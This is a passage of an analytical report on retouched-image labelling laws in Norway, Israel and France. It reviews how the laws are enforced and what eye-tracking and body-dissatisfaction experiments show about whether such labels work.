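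The other obvious difficulty is detection, because officials first have to find out what the person looked like before the picture was retouched. Rules on cosmetic clinics' advertising have been easier to enforce because officials could judge the advertisements by looking at them. In 2023 the authority and two health regulators examined clinics' advertising on social media. The authority sent 34 letters about advertisements that could put pressure on children to look a certain way, and all the clinics had complied by the end of the year. In April 2025 it warned three more clinics that it might ban their advertisements and impose coercive fines, and the clinics deleted the posts or hid them from children.

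The authority has asked for technical help with enforcement. In 2023 it said that the number of social media posts made supervision difficult and that it would look further into tools for detecting retouching. In 2025 it bought licences for a digital supervision tool as part of a project on advertising to children, and it had 15 million kroner to continue the work in 2026. The project covers unlawful marketing to children in general, so it may or may not help with retouched bodies.

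Penalties may also be hard to impose, because the authority can penalise a past breach only if it was serious or repeated. In February 2025, the Market Council overturned a penalty because it was unsure whether two breaches were enough. That case involved a different law, which requires companies to be open about human rights in their supply chains. The authority then dropped its cases against six other companies, which also involved two breaches each. If the council took a similar view of retouching, the authority might need to prove at least three breaches by an advertiser, with the original files for each, unless it could show that one was serious.

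### What influencers do with a simpler label

Influencers have long had to make clear when a post is advertising. This duty is easier to enforce than the retouching rule, because an inspector only has to show that the influencer is promoting something for commercial gain. It therefore gives a rough idea of what to expect from the retouching rule.

The results are discouraging. In 2022, Forbrukertilsynet found notices at the very edge of the picture, behind the username, in tiny letters or in a colour that blended into the background. In 2023 it found influencers who did not label advertisements for their own products, and it checked for the same practice again in autumn 2025. In September 2026, *Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame* (Hella, 2026) reported that the authority was stepping up its pursuit of influencers who still used seemingly casual everyday posts to sell their own products.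 They risked fines of up to 25 million kroner.

The retouching mark's fixed size, position and contrast should prevent most of the tricks from 2022, but only if influencers use the mark. Those who leave out a notice even when followers can easily see that it's missing have even less reason to admit to a filter nobody has noticed. Established brands may behave better, since they have more staff to check the rules and more to lose from a public case.

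Kom24 reports on a survey in which both young people and marketers were sceptical of the label, for different reasons. Marketers' doubts are more likely to hinder compliance because marketers are among those who have to apply it. Influencer agencies sounded more positive, telling Kom24 they thought the great majority of clients would have no problem with labelling.

Before the law existed, teenagers in workshops described in the Norwegian Media Authority's report *Reklame i sosiale medier* thought that good information and clear labelling could reduce the pressure somewhat. Several also supported labelling retouched pictures. The workshops and the survey used different participants and methods, so comparing them can't show that the law disappointed young people.

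### France: a large fine and little evidence of its use

France can fine advertisers who omit the label, which Israel could not do in 2017, but this doesn't show how often advertisers actually pay fines. The labelling duty is in France's public health code, while the rule on models' medical certificates is in the labour code and carries a possible prison sentence as well as a fine. Gutreich, who wrote a few months before the French label became compulsory, wondered whether the rules were in separate codes because it was unclear which authority should be responsible for what.

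The clearest sign that the French law has had an effect is still Getty Images' ban on photos in which models' bodies have been reshaped. The ban shows that one large supplier took the law seriously, but it doesn't show how fashion houses handle the campaigns they shoot themselves, or how many of their retouched pictures carry the required label.

### Do advertisers retouch less?

According to Kom24, Norway's authority believes its rule has a preventive effect despite the lack of penalties. The authority had already listed preventing body pressure in advertising, through guidance and the new law, among its results for 2022. But the work it described was mostly its own guidance, which does not show how much advertisers were retouching.

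The authority could still be right. Some advertisers obey a law without being threatened, and others may retouch less to avoid the mark. The brands that Zubi saw using the mark in February 2023 evidently knew the rule and followed it, although nobody had yet been fined and the authority was still looking into complaints. The mark's absence from influencers' feeds could mean that they are ignoring the rule or that they are retouching less.

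Forbrukertilsynet's experience with electricity companies gives reason to doubt that checking some advertisers would get others to apply the label. In spring 2023 the authority checked the 20 largest suppliers, which had about 85% of household customers. After two merged, it found breaches at all 19 remaining companies. It issued orders backed by coercive fines against 14 of them, and all 19 eventually complied. But it saw little improvement among suppliers that it had not checked and that had not asked for a guidance meeting.

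A check that covered most of the electricity market had little effect on the remaining companies, so two inspections are unlikely to have changed how Norwegian advertisers in general behave. The comparison is imperfect because electricity suppliers found their rules complicated, and some may have broken them by mistake. The retouching rule is easier to understand, so guidance alone may achieve more, but breaches are much easier to hide.

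Any early deterrent effect may also wear off. Israeli clients asked for medical certificates at first and then mostly stopped, perhaps because they realised that nobody would ask to see them. Advertisers could similarly stop applying a retouching label, in which case a survey in the first year would overstate long-term compliance.

A proper test of whether the rule deters retouching would compare finished advertisements with the original photographs, both before and after the rule took effect, and ideally do the same in a neighbouring country without a rule. If retouching fell only where the rule applied, that would be good evidence of deterrence. The older originals may be hard to get because advertisers had no labelling rule prompting them to keep the files. A government planning a new law could solve this by collecting a sample before it announces the start date.

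An advertiser can also comply fully and keep retouching. Adato's original bill would have banned slimming edits, but she accepted a label instead after negotiations with the minister. The scholars Galya Hildesheimer and Hemda Gur-Arie, whom Gutreich cites, objected that a labelled picture still presents the slimmed body as desirable, and thought the label might even make such editing seem legitimate. Where advertisers see labelled editing as legitimate, better enforcement will produce more labels without reducing retouching.

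Adato told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the law's value lay in the public discussion it provoked and in modelling agencies' commitment to its standards. She did not think its value depended on sanctions. The Israeli Association of Eating Disorders later said that the law had made people more aware of the dangers of weight loss but had not ended the problem.

A labelling law may well bring useful public discussion even if advertisers never apply a label. But it is harder to see a commitment to standards when hardly any client asks a leading agency for the certificates that the law requires. An ignored law may also do harm, because people who have heard of the labelling duty may assume that unlabelled pictures have not been retouched.

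## Testing whether viewers notice and believe the label

A label can fail because viewers overlook it, or because they read it and learn nothing new. A larger notice may solve the first problem but not the second, so a regulator needs to test separately whether viewers notice the label and whether they believe it.

### What an eye tracker shows

People see fine detail only at the centre of their field of vision, so they look at a picture by resting their eyes on one spot after another. Each rest is called a fixation. An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and uses the reflections to work out where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers mark out areas such as the label, the product and the model's legs, and measure how often and how long people look at each. These measurements show whether a viewer looked at the label, but not whether they understood or believed it.

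Bury used this method with 60 female students, 20 in each of three groups. Each student saw four fashion advertisements for 45 seconds each. One group saw no labels, and another saw a general label, "Warning: This image has been digitally altered". The third saw a label that also named the altered body parts, such as "to trim arms and waist".

The women looked at the labels. They spent 4.7% of the viewing time (about 2 seconds) on the general label and 10% (about 4.5 seconds) on the label naming body parts. Reading time probably explains much of the difference, since the general label had 7 words and the others had 12 to 16.

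Labels that named a body part also changed where the women looked next. Right after first looking at such a label, 54% of the women looked at a part it named, compared with 10% for the same parts in the general-label group. But over the full 45 seconds, the time spent looking at those parts hardly changed. In a perfume advertisement with a label about legs, for example, all three groups spent 10.3% to 10.8% of the time looking at the legs.

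Bury suspected that 45 seconds gave everyone time to look at every part of an advertisement. She therefore repeated the experiment with 120 women, 40 in each group, and showed each advertisement for 15 seconds.

| 15-second experiment | No label | General label | Label naming body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the label | 0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| Time on the product | 25.4% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Average time on each named body part | 10.7% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
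| Looked at a named part right after the label | – | 6% | 49% |

When they had less time, women who saw the label naming body parts looked at those parts more often, and for slightly longer, than women who saw the general label. This doesn't show whether the extra attention does harm. Neither label clearly changed how long women looked at the model's face or at her body as a whole. The clearest drop was in attention to the product.

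An average can obscure the fact that some viewers never saw the label. Bury's comparison of how quickly women first looked at the labels seems to include only 55 of the 80 women who saw labelled advertisements, perhaps because the other 25 missed at least one label.

### Size, position and wording

The labels in these experiments were in 12-point type and looked little like the Norwegian mark. Printed on an A4 page, as in a later experiment of Bury's, the general label would be about 9 centimetres long and 0.7 centimetres high. It would cover about 1% of the page, compared with about 7% for the Norwegian mark.

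French labels can be even less conspicuous. In *Effect of the Information about the Use and Non-Use of Photoshopping*, Pappenheim and Gierl reproduce two advertisements, one with the notice in tiny black letters at the bottom left and the other with it in white on the model's bare foot.

The Norwegian mark should therefore be easier to notice than Bury's labels under the same conditions, but labels are harder to notice outside the laboratory. Her participants took four to six seconds on average to first look at a label, so someone who scrolls past a post in two seconds may never see it, although a larger mark would probably attract attention sooner. Bury put each label in whichever corner suited the advertisement, so her results cannot show whether Norway's fixed position helps.

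A test that relied on memory gave much less encouraging results. Naderer, Peter and Karsay (2022) tested labels designed for Austrian tweens and teenagers on social media pictures. According to Pappenheim and Gierl, 54.8% of participants who had seen a text label later said that there was none, as did 37.1% of those who had seen a graphic one. Of those who had seen an unlabelled picture, 25.8% said that it had a label.

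These false reports mean that some of the correct answers were probably guesses. If people who missed the label guessed "yes" as often as people who had no label, the true share who noticed it, *n*, follows from:

share who report a label = *n* + (1 − *n*) × 0.258

Of those shown the text label, 45.2% reported it, which makes *n* about 26%. Of those shown the graphic label, 62.9% reported it, which makes *n* 50%. These figures don't contradict the eye-tracking results, because some people may have looked at the label and forgotten it. But a label is unlikely to change viewers' standards if they forget it within minutes.

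The researchers excluded everyone who answered this question wrongly, which cut the sample from 186 to 113. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring a label's effect on people who notice it, but a government needs to know the effect on everyone who sees the picture, including people who overlook the label.

Wording and format can also affect where people look. *(Don't) look here!* (Tiggemann, Brown and Thomas, 2019) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 260 female students viewed advertisements with no label or with one of four kinds: a disclaimer about digital alteration, a warning that such images might make women feel bad about themselves, a statement that the model was underweight, or a picture of a paintbrush. The statement about the model's weight drew attention to her body. A regulator that replaces a plain disclaimer with a more pointed health message may therefore draw more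 attention to the thin bodies it is worried about.

### Does the label make the picture seem less real?

Researchers measure belief mainly through perceived realism, which is how closely viewers think a picture matches the person's real appearance. On the scale Bury used, viewers rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is that the models looked as they would in person.

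She gave this scale to 280 women after they had looked at eleven advertisements with thin models. Half of the women saw a general label on each of them. In case a label comes too late to prevent an automatic comparison, half of each group first read that nearly all fashion advertisements are digitally altered, while the rest read about types of magazine. The average realism ratings in the four groups of 70 were:

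| Message beforehand | No label | General label |
|---|---|---|
| Types of magazine | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| Digital alteration | 2.59 | 2.57 |

The label lowered perceived realism by less than 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the message did not lower it at all. The spread of individual ratings gives the label's effect a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way. The results are therefore consistent with a drop of up to about 0.3 points, but not with a large one.

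The most likely explanation is that the women were already so suspicious of advertisements that the label could add little. Suppose a viewer is 95% sure that an advertisement is retouched. Even if she fully believes the label, her certainty can rise by only 5 percentage points, compared with 50 for a viewer who thinks the chances are even. Bury's rating scale probably didn't hide an effect, because the lowest possible score was 1 and the women's ratings could have gone lower.

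If this is right, a label should have more effect when people don't already suspect that a picture is retouched. Bury mentions a suggestion that magazine fashion shoots look more natural than advertisements, so readers may be less likely to assume that they are edited. Pappenheim and Gierl suggest that suspicion also depends on how heavily a picture is retouched. In their hypothetical example, a viewer who sees a moderately retouched model with a beauty level of 4 out of 6 suspects that the real woman is about 3.5. When heavy retouching raises the visible level to 6, the viewer is so sceptical that she guesses 3. If viewers do react this way, a label is least informative on the most heavily retouched pictures, which are the ones lawmakers usually have in mind.

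Bury also thought that teenage girls might learn more from labels than university students, because the girls may not yet know about retouching. The teenagers in the Norwegian interviews were well aware of it, which gives some reason for doubt. Younger children may be more likely to learn from labels, but that needs testing.

### Knowing that a picture is edited and still using it as a standard

A viewer can believe that a picture was edited and still treat it as a standard. A perceived-realism scale measures something close to that belief, so a regulator who sees the rating fall cannot assume that viewers have stopped treating the picture as a standard.

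After showing women the advertisements, Bury asked them directly how much they had thought about their own appearance and compared themselves with the models, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the 15-second experiment, the average rating was 3.63 without a label, 4.27 with the general label and 4.33 with the label naming body parts. In the experiment with 280 women, it was about 3.3 without a label and 3.5 with one. The increases were not large enough to rule out chance, but neither experiment showed the decrease that the label is supposed to produce.

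Women who found the models more realistic tended to compare themselves with them more, but the correlation was weak (0.23). Differences in perceived realism accounted for about 5% of the differences in comparison, so even a label that made pictures seem much less real might reduce comparison only slightly.

MacCallum and Widdows discuss one reason why a viewer can believe a label and still not feel better. Drawing on work by Selimbegović and Chatard, they suggest that a label makes the viewer think more deeply about what the picture means, including the message that being beautiful means looking like this. She then knows that the body is artificial but is also more aware that it is the ideal.

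### What the label does to trust

Viewers may also draw conclusions about whoever retouched the picture. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people cope with attempts at persuasion by using persuasion knowledge, which is what they know about how advertisers try to influence them. This includes recognising that something is advertising and judging whether its methods are fair. A retouching label may prompt viewers to use this knowledge by revealing one of the methods.

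In *Illegally beautiful* (2025), Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues tested whether retouching labels change how much viewers trust an influencer and the brand she or he promotes. They showed 480 American adults an invented Instagram post in which an influencer promoted an invented skincare brand. The post had no label, a general label that the photo was retouched, a label stating which part was retouched, or one stating exactly how. Participants then rated the influencer and the brand on seven-point scales for integrity, goodwill and expertise, which together measured trust. The table shows the estimated change compared with no label.

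| Label | Trust in the influencer | Trust in the brand |
|---|---|---|
| General | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| States which part | −0.35 | −0.44 |
| States exactly how | −0.20 | −0.32 |

The general label had no clear effect. The label stating which part was retouched lowered trust in both the influencer and the brand, while the most detailed label clearly lowered trust only in the brand. But the effects of the three labels did not differ reliably, so the study does not show that more detailed labels lower trust more.

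None of the labels had a clear direct effect on how much participants liked the brand, wanted to look it up or compared their bodies with the influencer's. Pfeuffer and colleagues did find indirect effects through trust and persuasion knowledge. For the label stating which part was retouched, the indirect effect on body comparison is the product of three estimates:

- the label lowered trust in the brand by 0.44
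- each point of trust went with 0.59 points of more favourable judgements about the persuasion
- each point of those judgements went with 0.58 points more comparison

−0.44 × 0.59 × 0.58 ≈ −0.15

This is weak evidence that the label reduces comparison by making people wary. The researchers randomly assigned only the label. The other two steps are correlations between answers in one questionnaire, and people who like a post may engage with it more in every way. The estimated direct effect was +0.13, though it could easily be zero. Adding it to the indirect effect gives −0.02, or practically no change.

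The researchers nevertheless advise that labels will make brands and influencers seem more trustworthy, although their own results suggest the opposite. Viewers might give an advertiser some credit for honesty if it discloses retouching voluntarily, but a compulsory label gives them little reason to think the advertiser chose to be honest.

Pappenheim and Gierl studied attitudes to brands in two experiments with young women. For the first, they made four versions of an advertisement for each of 22 real brands. The model was either retouched or unretouched, and each image appeared with or without a notice saying which. Each participant saw one version. For beauty products, the notice about retouching lowered opinions of the brand, while the notice that the model was unretouched tended to improve them. That makes sense, because a viewer who learns that software smoothed the model's skin has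 less reason to credit the face cream.

### The advertiser's incentive

These findings give advertisers a reason to avoid the label. In Bury's 15-second experiment, women spent about 15% less time looking at the product when the ad carried the general label, and 28% less when the label named body parts. A beauty brand may also lose goodwill. Advertisers can limit these losses by retouching less, which the deterrence route relies on, but they can also make the label hard to see or leave it out.

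For an advertiser who cares only about money, leaving it out pays if:

expected loss from the label > chance of a fine × size of the fine

Suppose that a label would cost a brand €5,000 in lost sales and that the fine for omitting it is €37,500. The brand saves money on average by omitting the label unless the chance of a fine is above about 13%. At Norway's rate of two inspections in three years, a typical advertiser's chance of a fine is far lower. A conspicuous, informative label is likely to cost the advertiser more than a small, vague one, so a government that improves the label may also have to inspect more.

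The same research suggests that advertisers who stop retouching could benefit from advertising that fact. Dove and the clothing brand Aerie have already advertised this voluntarily. But such a notice is valuable only if it is true, and an inspector would again need the original file to check it.

### Testing a proposed label before it becomes law

A government could test noticing and belief with one experiment:

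1. **Choose realistic pictures.** Include light and heavy retouching, and both advertisements and influencers' posts. Make one version without a label, one with the proposed label and one with a plausible alternative. Use the smallest size that the law would allow.
2. **Recruit the people whom the law is meant to protect.** If that includes 13-year-olds, university students are a poor substitute. Ask a separate group how likely they think it is that each unlabelled picture is retouched. If nearly everyone is already sure, the label has little to teach them.
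3. **Let people browse.** Randomly assign participants to a version and place the pictures in a feed or magazine that they go through at their own speed. Don't mention labels.
4. **Measure noticing.** Use eye tracking with some participants to see how many never look at the label and how long the others take to find it. Ask everyone afterwards whether there was a label, including those who had none, and correct for false reports.
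5. **Ask about belief in separate questions.** Ask whether someone edited the picture, how closely it matches the real person, and how much the participant compared herself with that person. Put the comparison question first, so that the questions about editing don't influence the answer.
6. **Count everyone.** Compare all the people who had a label with all the people who did not, whether or not they noticed it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2), the experiment needs about 390 people in each group. Decide in advance what result would justify the label.
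7. **Measure trust in the brand and the influencer.** A large drop means that advertisers will have more reason to evade the rule, and the government can budget for inspections accordingly.

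## Measuring the effect on body dissatisfaction

Researchers have tested since at least 2012 whether labels keep women from feeling worse about their bodies. In most of these experiments, women who saw labelled pictures ended up about as dissatisfied as women who saw the same pictures without labels. These results make a large average benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Labels may not be able to do more than that, because seeing the pictures in one sitting does little measurable harm.

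### What each comparison can show

Tiggemann, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Warning: This image has been digitally altered*, followed the usual procedure but added a group that saw no models. They randomly divided 320 female students into five groups of 64, so any differences between the groups at the start would be due to chance. Each woman marked the 100-millimetre lines, looked at 14 double-page fashion spreads and marked the lines again. The added group saw only products, such as shoes and handbags. The other four groups saw mostly thin models, with no label or with a small, large or very large one. The very large label covered 7% of the page, the size Israeli law requires.

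The table gives average dissatisfaction afterwards, from 0 to 100, adjusted for what the women had reported beforehand.

| Pictures | Dissatisfaction afterwards |
|---|---|
| Products only | 46.5 |
| Thin models, no label | 50.1 |
| Thin models, small label | 48.8 |
| Thin models, large label | 51.1 |
| Thin models, very large label | 49.9 |

Women in the four groups that saw models ended up 3.5 points more dissatisfied than women in the product group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.3 to 6.7 points. Handbags differ from models in more than thinness, so this comparison has the weakness that Bould and colleagues criticised in older experiments. But it does establish that there was some harm for a label to prevent. Without a product group, a researcher who finds no benefit from a label cannot tell whether the label failed or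 the pictures were harmless.

The label's own effect is the difference between the groups that saw labelled models and the group that saw unlabelled ones. On average, the three labelled groups were 0.2 points less dissatisfied than the unlabelled group, with an interval from 3.5 points less to 3.1 points more. The label that met the Israeli size requirement did no better than the one in small print.

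A change in ratings within a single group is much weaker evidence than a difference between groups, because ratings can drift when a woman is bored or has already answered the question. The first ratings are useful mainly because women differ greatly in how they feel about their bodies, and adjusting for those differences makes the comparison between groups far more precise.

### Experiments with advertisements and fashion shoots

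The earliest and best-known favourable result comes from *Reality check* (Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues, 2012), in which 102 female students viewed fashion spreads with either no label, a general label, or a label that stated how the picture had been changed. Women who saw either label reported less body dissatisfaction than women who saw none, whether or not they had internalised the thin ideal, but their mood was no better.

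The same research group soon got a different result with advertisements. In *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements*, Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments, with 120 and 114 students, again comparing no label, a general label and a detailed one. The type of label made no clear difference to body dissatisfaction in either experiment.

Ata, Thompson and Small compared a disclaimer with an actual warning. In *Effects of exposure to thin-ideal media images on body dissatisfaction* (2013), they showed pictures of thin models to 342 female students. The disclaimer described a "Retouched photograph aimed at changing a person's physical appearance", while the warning was that trying to look as thin as the model might be dangerous to the viewer's health. In later papers, the Flinders group counts this experiment among those in which disclaimers had no benefit.

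Labels may have failed to help in earlier experiments because most researchers asked participants to rate the layout and creativity of every advertisement, which could have left them too little attention to undo an automatic comparison with the models. Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2016) tested this explanation with 378 women and three sets of instructions in *The effect of digital alteration disclaimer labels on social comparison*. They expected labels to help the women who simply looked at the advertisements. Among those women, average dissatisfaction afterwards was 50.2 without a label, 53.1 with a general label and 49.1 with a label naming the altered body parts. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. Across all three sets of instructions, the averages were 51.2, 53.1 and 50.6.

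The largest experiments used adult women instead of students. Frederick and colleagues report two of them, with 1,268 and 820 participants, in *Reducing the negative effects of media exposure on body image* (2016). The women's average age was 35, according to Chapman University, where the researchers worked. Participants saw pictures of swimsuit models, some with a label in red that read "WARNING, this photo has been photoshopped." Others were "subvertised" with an added comment mocking the advertisement, such as a thought bubble in which the model remembers eating her last cheeseburger five years ago.

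Neither labeling the images nor mocking them raised body satisfaction. They also didn't reduce the desire to be thin in the first experiment or comparison with the models in the second. The team's poster, *The Effectiveness of Warning Labels and Subvertising on Reducing the Harmful Effects*, reports that body image varied with how much women compared themselves, but did not vary with the kind of picture they saw.

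This left the 2012 result unexplained. One difference was that Slater and colleagues had used fashion shoots, which readers may be less likely to suspect of retouching. In 2017, Tiggemann and colleagues tried to repeat the finding with fashion shoots and failed. They thought that the first result might have been a fluke, or that fashion shoots had since become more stylised and women better informed about retouching. A fluke is plausible because the 2012 groups had only about 34 women each. If the other explanation is right, a label that worked in 2012 would probably be less useful today.

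Changing the label's content did not help either. In *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements* (2018), Tiggemann and Brown showed 340 students the four kinds of label later used in the eye-tracking experiment, from a plain disclaimer to a picture of a paintbrush. None made women less dissatisfied with their bodies than having no label did.

Explaining retouching beforehand was no more successful. Frey's *Do Photoshop Disclaimers Work?* describes a Flinders experiment in which 363 students read one of three news stories, two of them about photo manipulation or unrealistic bodies, and then saw advertisements with or without labels. Their body dissatisfaction rose whichever story they read and whether or not the advertisements were labelled.

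In *Can Disclaimer Labels or Dove Evolution Commercial Mitigate Negative Effects*, Cragg, Mulgrew and Kannis-Dymand (2019) compared general and detailed labels with a film by the soap brand Dove that shows how make-up and software transform a model's face. The 287 participants understood the purpose of the film and the labels, but their body satisfaction still fell. This fits the suspicion that poor comprehension is not why such measures fall short.

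Researchers have studied men much less than women. Donahue (2020), in the dissertation *Reducing the impact of exposure to idealized body images across genders*, showed advertisements with idealised bodies to 411 people, of whom about 190 were not women. Labels did not reduce body dissatisfaction in men or women, and adding a media literacy lesson did not make them work better.

Tiggemann and colleagues (2017) mention a later experiment, by Harmon and Rudd in 2016, that found a small benefit from labels on advertisements. But few findings are favourable, and researchers could not replicate the one they tried hardest to repeat.

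### Experiments with social media posts

On social media, a notice about editing can come from the person in the picture or other users, as well as from an advertiser who is legally required to give one. *Digital modification and body image on social media* (Tiggemann, 2022) reviews research on labels, captions, hashtags and comments. These forms matter for the Norwegian rule because it applies to influencers, whose advertisements look much like their other posts.

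Fardouly and Holland (2018), in *Social media is not real life*, showed idealised social media pictures to 164 American women aged 18 to 25. The pictures made the women feel worse about their bodies with or without disclaimer comments, and the comments had no effect on their mood. But the participants liked the woman in the picture less if she had added the disclaimers herself.

Livingston, Holland and Fardouly (2020) got much the same result in *Exposing digital posing*, where the poster admitted in a caption that the picture was unrealistic. The captions did not reduce comparison or soften the pictures' effect on mood or body dissatisfaction. They again gave viewers a slightly worse impression of the poster, whom they found less warm.

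In *The effects of self-disclaimer Instagram captions on young women's mood* (2021), McComb, Gobin and Mills randomly assigned 311 students to see a thin woman's Instagram photographs with no caption or with a caption that admitted editing in general terms, admitted it in detail or gave a warning. Body satisfaction, happiness and confidence fell in all four groups, and none of the captions made a clear difference to body image or mood. Anxiety also fell, which is unexpected if the pictures were simply upsetting. Every group saw the same woman, so the experiment is a fair test of the captions but cannot show which of these changes the pictures caused.

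Two theses add a little evidence. *The effect of self-disclaimer captions on young women's mood and body image*, a Croatian experiment, suggests that captions about editing can reduce bad mood and body dissatisfaction in some women, depending on individual differences such as how readily they edit their own photographs. *The Effect of Disclaimer Labels on the Internalization of Beauty Ideals*, a master's thesis, found that labels did not change how far 91 women had adopted beauty ideals as their own. This is unsurprising, since a single viewing is unlikely to change an ideal held for many years.

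The most encouraging social media result comes from critical comments rather than retouching labels. PsyPost's *Study suggests reality check comments on Instagram images can help protect* describes research by Tiggemann in which comments calling pictures unrealistic and unattainable lessened the rise in young women's dissatisfaction. Such comments go further than a retouching label, which only indicates that someone edited the picture and leaves the viewer to infer that she should not compare herself with it. Lawmakers could write a more pointed label, but an advertiser's compulsory notice may not influence viewers as much as another user's spontaneous objection.

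Since 2023, researchers who study labels on posts have largely measured outcomes other than body dissatisfaction. Pfeuffer and colleagues looked at trust and comparison. KBEW 98 Country's *University study shows how teens react to influencers retouched photos* reports on an experiment by Mucundorfeanu and Balaban that examined suspicion of retouching and trust in brands among 148 Romanians aged 15 to 18. McGill University's *Posting digitally enhanced photos of yourself could have a social cost* (2025) is about the person in the portrait, who may suffer socially if it carries a label. These findings are useful to influencers deciding whether to comply, but they provide little evidence on whether labels protect viewers.

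Specialists are no more optimistic about labels now. The research summary *Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* (2026) rates body-positive content as more promising than labels for improving young people's body image. In the Children and Screens webinar *Why some social media use affects body image* (January 2026), the psychologist Jennifer Mills discussed why labels on altered pictures often fail to dispel insecurity.

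### Putting the experiments together

Mills had reviewed the evidence with Sarah McComb in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* (2020). They searched two databases and found 15 peer-reviewed experiments on women published before 22 February 2019. They concluded that, overall, disclaimers did not reduce body dissatisfaction or bad mood. York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* (2019) reports that 11 of the studies found no benefit, three found a medium-sized benefit, and one found a small to medium harm.

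The 11 negative results out of 15 do not show that the true effect is zero. Counting results gives a study with 100 participants the same weight as one with 1,000, and small studies usually fail to detect small but real effects.

The three favourable results among the 15 studies are more than chance would usually produce if each study made only one statistical test. If labels had no effect, a test with the usual 5% error rate would have a 2.5% chance of a false result in the favourable direction, and the chance of three or more such results among 15 studies would be about 0.6%. However, researchers usually test several labels and outcomes, which makes false positives more likely, and journals tend to prefer positive findings.

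The size of the reported benefits is also suspicious. A "medium" effect conventionally means a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, which is roughly 14 points on the 100-millimetre lines. That is about four times the harm that the pictures did in the 2017 experiment. A label that only undoes a picture's harm could have such a large effect only if the pictures were far more harmful than the ones in that experiment.

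Danthinne and colleagues conducted another systematic review, with a meta-analysis, in *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020) because individual findings differed. The two reviews appeared within months of each other and drew on the same small field, so they are not independent.

Two of the Flinders experiments used almost the same method and the same scale, and both teams published enough detail for a simple pooled estimate. The table shows how much more dissatisfied women were with their bodies after seeing images with a label than without one, averaged over the different labels. A negative number means the labels helped. The pooled estimate weights each experiment by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so the more precise one counts for more.

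| Experiment | Effect of labels, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, 378 women | +0.6 | −2.3 to +3.5 |
| Fashion shoots, 256 women | −0.2 | −3.5 to +3.1 |
| Combined | +0.3 | −1.9 to +2.5 |

The figures in Bury and colleagues imply that the ratings have a standard deviation of about 28 points, which makes the combined effect a Cohen's *d* of 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.09. That interval is narrow by the usual standards, and it excludes even a benefit that psychologists would call small. But both experiments came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of participant, so the interval reflects only chance variation, not how the effect might differ among other viewers.

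### "No effect found" and "no effect"

Whether an experiment could have detected a benefit depends on its statistical power, which is the chance of getting a clear result when the effect is real. For the customary 80% power and 5% error rate, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The formula is for studies that compare only ratings taken after participants see the images. Studies that also use ratings from before need fewer participants. In the experiment with 378 women, the first ratings accounted for 76% of the variation in the later ones. Using them would leave 24% of the variation unexplained and reduce the required number of participants to 24% of the formula's result.

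| True effect (*d*) | Per group, ratings afterwards only | Per group, ratings before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 380 |

If participants give ratings only after seeing the images, an experiment with 100 people per group can reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 but will usually miss one of 0.1. If they also give ratings beforehand, it can reliably detect an effect of about 0.2. The groups had about 40 women each in the two experiments from 2013, 64 in the 2017 experiment, 78 in the Instagram experiment and 126 for each label in the experiment by Bury and colleagues. Frederick and colleagues would have had about 420 per group in their larger experiment if they divided the women evenly among three kinds of picture.

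An effect of 0.2 is more than a label can be expected to produce. The pictures in the 2017 experiment raised dissatisfaction by 3.5 points, a *d* of about 0.13. A label can at best undo that harm, so its largest possible effect would be about 0.13, and a label that removed half of the harm would have an effect of about 0.06. Detecting the smaller effect would take nearly 1,000 women per group with ratings before and after, or about 4,000 per group without the earlier ratings. None of these experiments was that large.

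The interval around zero is tight, but the evidence is much less conclusive when compared with the 3.5 points of dissatisfaction that the pictures added. The combined estimate ranges from labels reducing dissatisfaction by 1.9 points, more than half of that increase, to labels raising it by 2.5 points. A regulator can confidently say that labels don't make a noticeable difference to the average student in one sitting. But researchers haven't shown that labels are useless, since a benefit of one or two points for each of a million viewers might be worth having if the label cost little.

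The dissatisfaction ratings would probably have detected a benefit if the labels had produced one. In the experiment by Bury and colleagues, women whose instructions invited comparison with the models ended up 7.3 points more dissatisfied than women who rated the layout and creativity. The ratings are evidently sensitive enough to detect a change in how women think about the pictures, but the labels did not cause such a change.

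### Would labels work better in everyday life?

Defenders of labels can reply that half an hour in a laboratory is too short a test. Ata and colleagues suggested that women need time to think through what a label means, and the Flinders researchers also think repeated exposure might help. Few researchers have tested this. Cragg and colleagues followed participants for two weeks, but the follow-up measured only media literacy, which had not improved.

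The label is supposed to stop the comparison while the viewer is looking at the picture, so there is little reason to assume that a benefit appears later. Laboratory conditions also favour the label in one respect, because participants have 45 seconds with each picture and few distractions.

The research can fairly be criticized for relying heavily on Australian students, but studies of other groups have not produced better results so far. Frederick and colleagues tested adult women, and Donahue tested men. The serious gap is in research on adolescents, whom the Norwegian law particularly aims to protect. McComb and Mills called for such research in 2020, and McComb and colleagues did so again in 2021.

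A few findings hint at what such research would show. Tiggemann and colleagues (2017) cite a survey in which most adults doubted that labels would improve body image, while adolescent girls were more hopeful but still somewhat sceptical. These expectations are not evidence of an effect. In the Austrian experiment with tweens and teenagers, labels did little even to convey that the pictures were unrealistic.

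Forskning.no's *Unge gjennomskuer sosiale medier. Likevel blir de påvirket* (2026) reports Norwegian research in which young people knew that algorithms decide what they see on social media, but many were still influenced in their views of exercise, body ideals and their own health. Knowing how a feed works is different from knowing that a particular picture is retouched, but here too, understanding the medium did not give much protection.

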